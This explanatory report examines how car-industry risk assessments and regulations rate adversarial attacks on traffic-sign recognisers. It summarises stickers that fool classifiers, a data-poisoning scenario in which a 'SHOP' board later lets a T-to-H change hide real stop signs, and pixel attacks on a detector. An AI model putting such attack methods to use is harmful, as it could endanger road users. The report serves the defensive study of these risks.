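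The assessment should also consider how one attack can make another easier. Copying the model does not itself harm road users, but a copy might save the sticker's designer months of trials, so protecting the parameters can reduce a safety risk.

### When the rating method decides the order

The standard's simplest example method rates attacks only by how the attacker reaches the target. Attacks over a network are rated high, those from an adjacent network medium, local ones low and physical ones very low. An update from a hacked server arrives over a network, so its risk is 5. If the sticker counts as physical, its risk is 2. The points method ranked the sticker as the higher risk when a transferred sticker works and the attacker has to break into the server.

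The remaining method uses the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a widely used scale for software flaws. It multiplies numbers for the attack vector $V$, the complexity $C$, the privileges required $P$ and the involvement of a user $U$:

$$E = 8.22 \cdot V \cdot C \cdot P \cdot U$$

For a physical attack, $V$ is 0.20 and the other three factors multiply to at most 0.556, so $E$ can't exceed 0.91. The standard's example rates any $E$ up to 1.05 as very low. Breier and Hou therefore criticise both methods for rating every physical attack as very low, however weak the protection.

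A sticker may not count as a physical attack in this sense, because the attacker touches the sign, not the car. An engineer could argue that the attack reaches the camera from nearby and call it adjacent, which would make its risk 4. Neither category fits the sticker well, because both describe ways of reaching a computer.

The points method avoids this problem but is sensitive to small changes in judgement. In *Model-Free Stealthy Attack on Vehicle Systems and Its Implications for ISO/SAE 21434* (2026), an attack that needs no prior knowledge of the system scores 8 points. If it needed that knowledge, it would score 21, and its feasibility rating would fall from high to low. Breier and Hou also report criticism from within the industry that analysts interpret "window of opportunity" very differently. They cite an earlier finding that a single value can't express the effort of attacking a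 machine-learning model in a car.

None of these methods accounts for how many cars an attack affects. The highest impact rating is "severe", so a sticker at one junction and a backdoor in a whole fleet can get the same rating. A team that follows the matrix mechanically could spend its budget on the sticker and neglect the backdoor, which could injure far more people.

### Scores for each property, and what professionals worry about

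A TARA produces one number per threat, which can hide a weakness in confidentiality, integrity or availability. *Risk Management Framework for Machine Learning Security* (Breier, Baldwin and colleagues, 2020) instead scores each property separately. An organisation enters how important its assets and tasks are, and rates how well it protects its data, models and the systems around them. The framework assigns each protective measure a weight for each property. The scores describe the defences rather than the difficulty of a particular attack, so they complement a TARA but can't replace it.

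Such weights depend on people's judgement. Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, asked 12 security or machine-learning professionals to rate their concern about each property from 1 to 5. The respondents considered confidentiality and integrity crucial for the data that go into models, and availability less so. The paper gives no scores, so the size of the difference is unknown.

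The survey also can't show whether industry and academia disagree about this. The academic half of the study involved 15 students who tried two security puzzles, and their questionnaire didn't ask about the three properties. The professionals were a small and unusual group, recruited through a conference for women in cybersecurity and a university alumni network. Eight of them, all with experience of neural networks, were asked which attack best described the danger to such networks. Five picked poisoned training data, two picked altered inputs and one picked reverse engineering. For sign recognisers, the evidence from cars suggests that altered inputs are the greater danger, since the attacks that have worked on the road all used altered or false signs.

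### Two attacks in an EU report

Dede and colleagues prepared their 2021 report for ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, with the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. They rate hypothetical attacks on automated cars without using the standard's points. Their ratings include how far an attack can spread (the "cascade effect"), which the standard's matrix leaves out.

| Attack | Impact | Cascade effect | Ease of detection | Recovery effort |
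|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered signs or road markings | Medium to high | Low | Easy to hard | Medium |
| Poisoned training data | High | Medium | Easy to difficult | High |
| Malicious update from a hacked server | High to crucial | High | Medium | Medium to high |

In the poisoning scenario, an attacker shows cars a board shaped like a stop sign that reads "SHOP". The cars stop and report an anomaly, and a human operator teaches the model not to stop for it. After the next update, the attacker can make cars ignore a real stop sign just by changing its T to an H. Dede and colleagues rate the cascade effect as medium, although they note that the update would reach the whole fleet. The rating makes some sense because the attacker still has to alter each sign.

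They also attacked their own sign recogniser, a YOLOv5 detector trained on German street scenes. In one attack, they changed an image's pixels so slightly that it looked much the same to a person. The detector found the scene's two signs in the original image but reported more than 100 in the altered one. The report classes this as an attack on availability, because so many detections could slow the car's response or make it ignore real signs. The attack also breaches integrity, since nearly all the reported signs are false.

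In the other attack, which the report classes as an attack on integrity, a small sticker-like pattern made the detector read a "keep right" sign as "priority road". Both attacks altered image files, and neither was tested with a printed sticker or on the road. The flood of false signs also requires access to the car's internal computer, and an attacker with that access might find easier ways to cause harm. The two examples illustrate the properties well, but neither has a reported success rate, and they would do little to change a feasibility rating.

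### Trying to repeat a published attack

Two of the report's contributors, Hamon and Junklewitz, later tried to reproduce GRAPHITE, a published method for designing stickers that fool sign classifiers. In *Exploring the Feasibility of Physical Adversarial Attacks* (2023), presented at the AI conference ECAI, they used the version in which the attacker knows the model's parameters. They examined whether other people could repeat the published results and whether the attack would work under realistic conditions.

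They had to write much of the code themselves because the paper left out important settings and the published code had faults. Their stickers eventually worked on 75.37% of the test variations on average, close to the 77.53% achieved with the original code. The method had used the same kinds of variations to design the stickers. With a different set, the figure fell to 54.97%, which suggests that the stickers were partly tailored to the test.

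Simulated road conditions weakened the attack further. Stickers that worked 70% of the time without added distortion worked 23% of the time when the perspective changed. The rate fell to between 7% and 18% when the sticker was also slightly rotated and off-colour, and the brightness and colour saturation changed. In the laboratory, Hamon and Junklewitz stuck printed patches on a real European stop sign. Changes in lighting had little effect, but a small change in camera angle could determine whether the attack worked.

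They concluded that such attacks need significant resources and knowledge under real road conditions, and that this would lower any threat assessment. They did not assign an ISO/SAE 21434 rating. In the illustrative assessment, their experience supports an estimate of six months rather than one month for the sticker attack, which gives a risk of 3 instead of 5.

However, the study covers only one method, while a TARA bases its rating on the easiest path. Hamon and Junklewitz mention that an attacker might get a similar effect by modifying a sign at random. Part of the difficulty came from poor documentation, which somebody could fix by publishing better code. The study is good evidence that copying an attack from a paper was hard in 2023, but weaker evidence that making the stickers will remain hard.

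### A trial audit

An audit checks the recogniser itself instead of estimating the attacker's effort. In *Towards Audit Requirements for AI-Based Systems in Mobility* (2023), Alagarswamy, Berghoff and colleagues proposed 50 requirements for AI in vehicles. The team came mainly from the car supplier ZF and Germany's Federal Office for Information Security. They compared ten driving functions and chose a traffic-sign assistant for a trial because it was simple to build and attack, although they rated it low in importance for safety.

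They trained a ResNet-18 classifier on the German benchmark and audited it against three of the 50 requirements, of which it passed two. Documents and code showed that the training and test images were separate, and maps of the pixels that influenced the classifier's output showed that it relied on the signs rather than the background. The third requirement was that performance stay acceptable in the worst case, which the team defined as accuracy above 90%.

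| Condition | Accuracy | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated heavy rain | 79% | Fail |
| Digital attack by projected gradient descent | 21% | Fail |

The audit's result depends heavily on the choice of test. The pixel maps showed that the classifier used the right part of the image, but it still misread almost four out of five attacked images, so the maps are little evidence of security. The 90% threshold was only an example, and Alagarswamy and colleagues say that experts would have to justify a real one. The attack was also severe. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, its limit of 0.3 allows each pixel to change by about 77 of the 256 levels.

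The team acknowledge that physical attacks are a larger threat and more important to test. Their audit also left out the detector and any memory for signs, and none of the 50 requirements covered privacy. A real car might do better or worse than this classifier. An auditor can check a requirement about worst-case performance only if it specifies a condition, a measure and a pass mark, and there is no agreement on any of these for altered signs.

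### The rules in force

In many countries, a carmaker can't sell a new model without type approval, the official confirmation that the design meets the rules. To get this approval under UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), the carmaker must have a cybersecurity management system and a risk assessment of the vehicle. The current text includes a third supplement, in force since 10 January 2025. The UK's approval authority, the Vehicle Certification Agency, says in its guidance *Cyber Security and Software Updating* that the regulation covers passenger cars and goods vehicles, and that its requirements map closely to ISO/SAE 21434.

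The regulation's Annex 5 lists threats that every manufacturer must consider. They include stolen cryptographic keys and compromised software updates, so the list largely covers the copied model and the backdoored update, but it does not mention adversarial examples. According to a summary by GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle rules, work reported at a UN session in September 2026 concerned vehicles built in several stages, approval authorities, component approvals and software identification, none of which is about AI.

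ISO/PAS 8800 covers the safety of AI in road vehicles. It was still a draft when Alagarswamy and colleagues wrote, and ISO published it in December 2024. It is a voluntary specification that helps manufacturers argue that errors by an AI component won't cause unreasonable danger. It doesn't replace a TARA, because it doesn't focus on errors that people cause on purpose.

The EU's AI Act comes closest to naming the sticker attack. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to resist outsiders' attempts to alter their outputs, and it lists data poisoning, adversarial examples and attacks on confidentiality among the threats. But under Article 2(2), most of the Act, including Article 15, doesn't apply directly to products covered by the laws in Section B of Annex I, which include vehicle type-approval law. Instead, the Commission must take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it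 writes future type-approval rules for AI safety components.

The EU's 2026 amendments to the Act took effect on 27 July, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines Introduces New Rules* (2026). They postponed the high-risk duties by 16 months for the uses listed in Annex III and by 12 months for products under Annex I, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The amending regulation's full title, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), also includes the EU's aviation and machinery regulations but no vehicle regulation. The indirect route for cars therefore seems to remain, and the new deadlines don't set a date from which Article 15 binds a car's sign recogniser.

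### Is a sticker a cyberattack?

Whether manufacturers must assess sticker attacks at all depends on how broadly one reads UN Regulation 155, which applies to cars but does not mention adversarial examples. The law that does mention them does not apply directly to cars.

One argument against including sticker attacks is that the regulation defines cybersecurity as protection from cyber threats to electrical or electronic components. A stop sign is not such a component, and an attacker who puts a sticker on it sends the car no data and changes none of its software. Alagarswamy and colleagues also argue that the regulation does not consider aspects specific to AI. Many of the usual remedies don't fit either, because a manufacturer can't put access controls on a street. One could instead treat the sticker like snow or faded paint, as a condition that a safe recogniser has to handle, and leave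 it to the safety standards.

But the same definition includes protecting the vehicle's functions, and reading signs is one of them. The regulation also requires manufacturers to consider any relevant risk beyond those in Annex 5. One of the annex's examples is a person who uses a magnet to make a gearbox sensor give a false reading. The magnet changes only what the sensor measures, leaving the sensor and its software intact, much as a sticker does with a camera.

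Researchers already apply the car industry's methods this way. Kühr, Hamad and colleagues, whose survey of vehicle cameras covers 42 security papers, used ISO/SAE 21434 to classify attacks, including stickers and projected images. *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (2026) cites an earlier threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA) of automated driving that included adversarial attacks on traffic signs. The procedure works because it starts from the damage, which is the same however the attacker makes the car miss a stop sign.

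The broader reading is more convincing, partly because leaving stickers to the safety standards would overlook that an attacker can choose the junction and the moment. But including stickers in a risk assessment doesn't oblige anyone to test them. A manufacturer could rate their feasibility as very low, write down a plausible reason and retain the risk. An approval authority that wanted more would have to specify which altered signs to use, how fast to drive past them and how many the car may misread.
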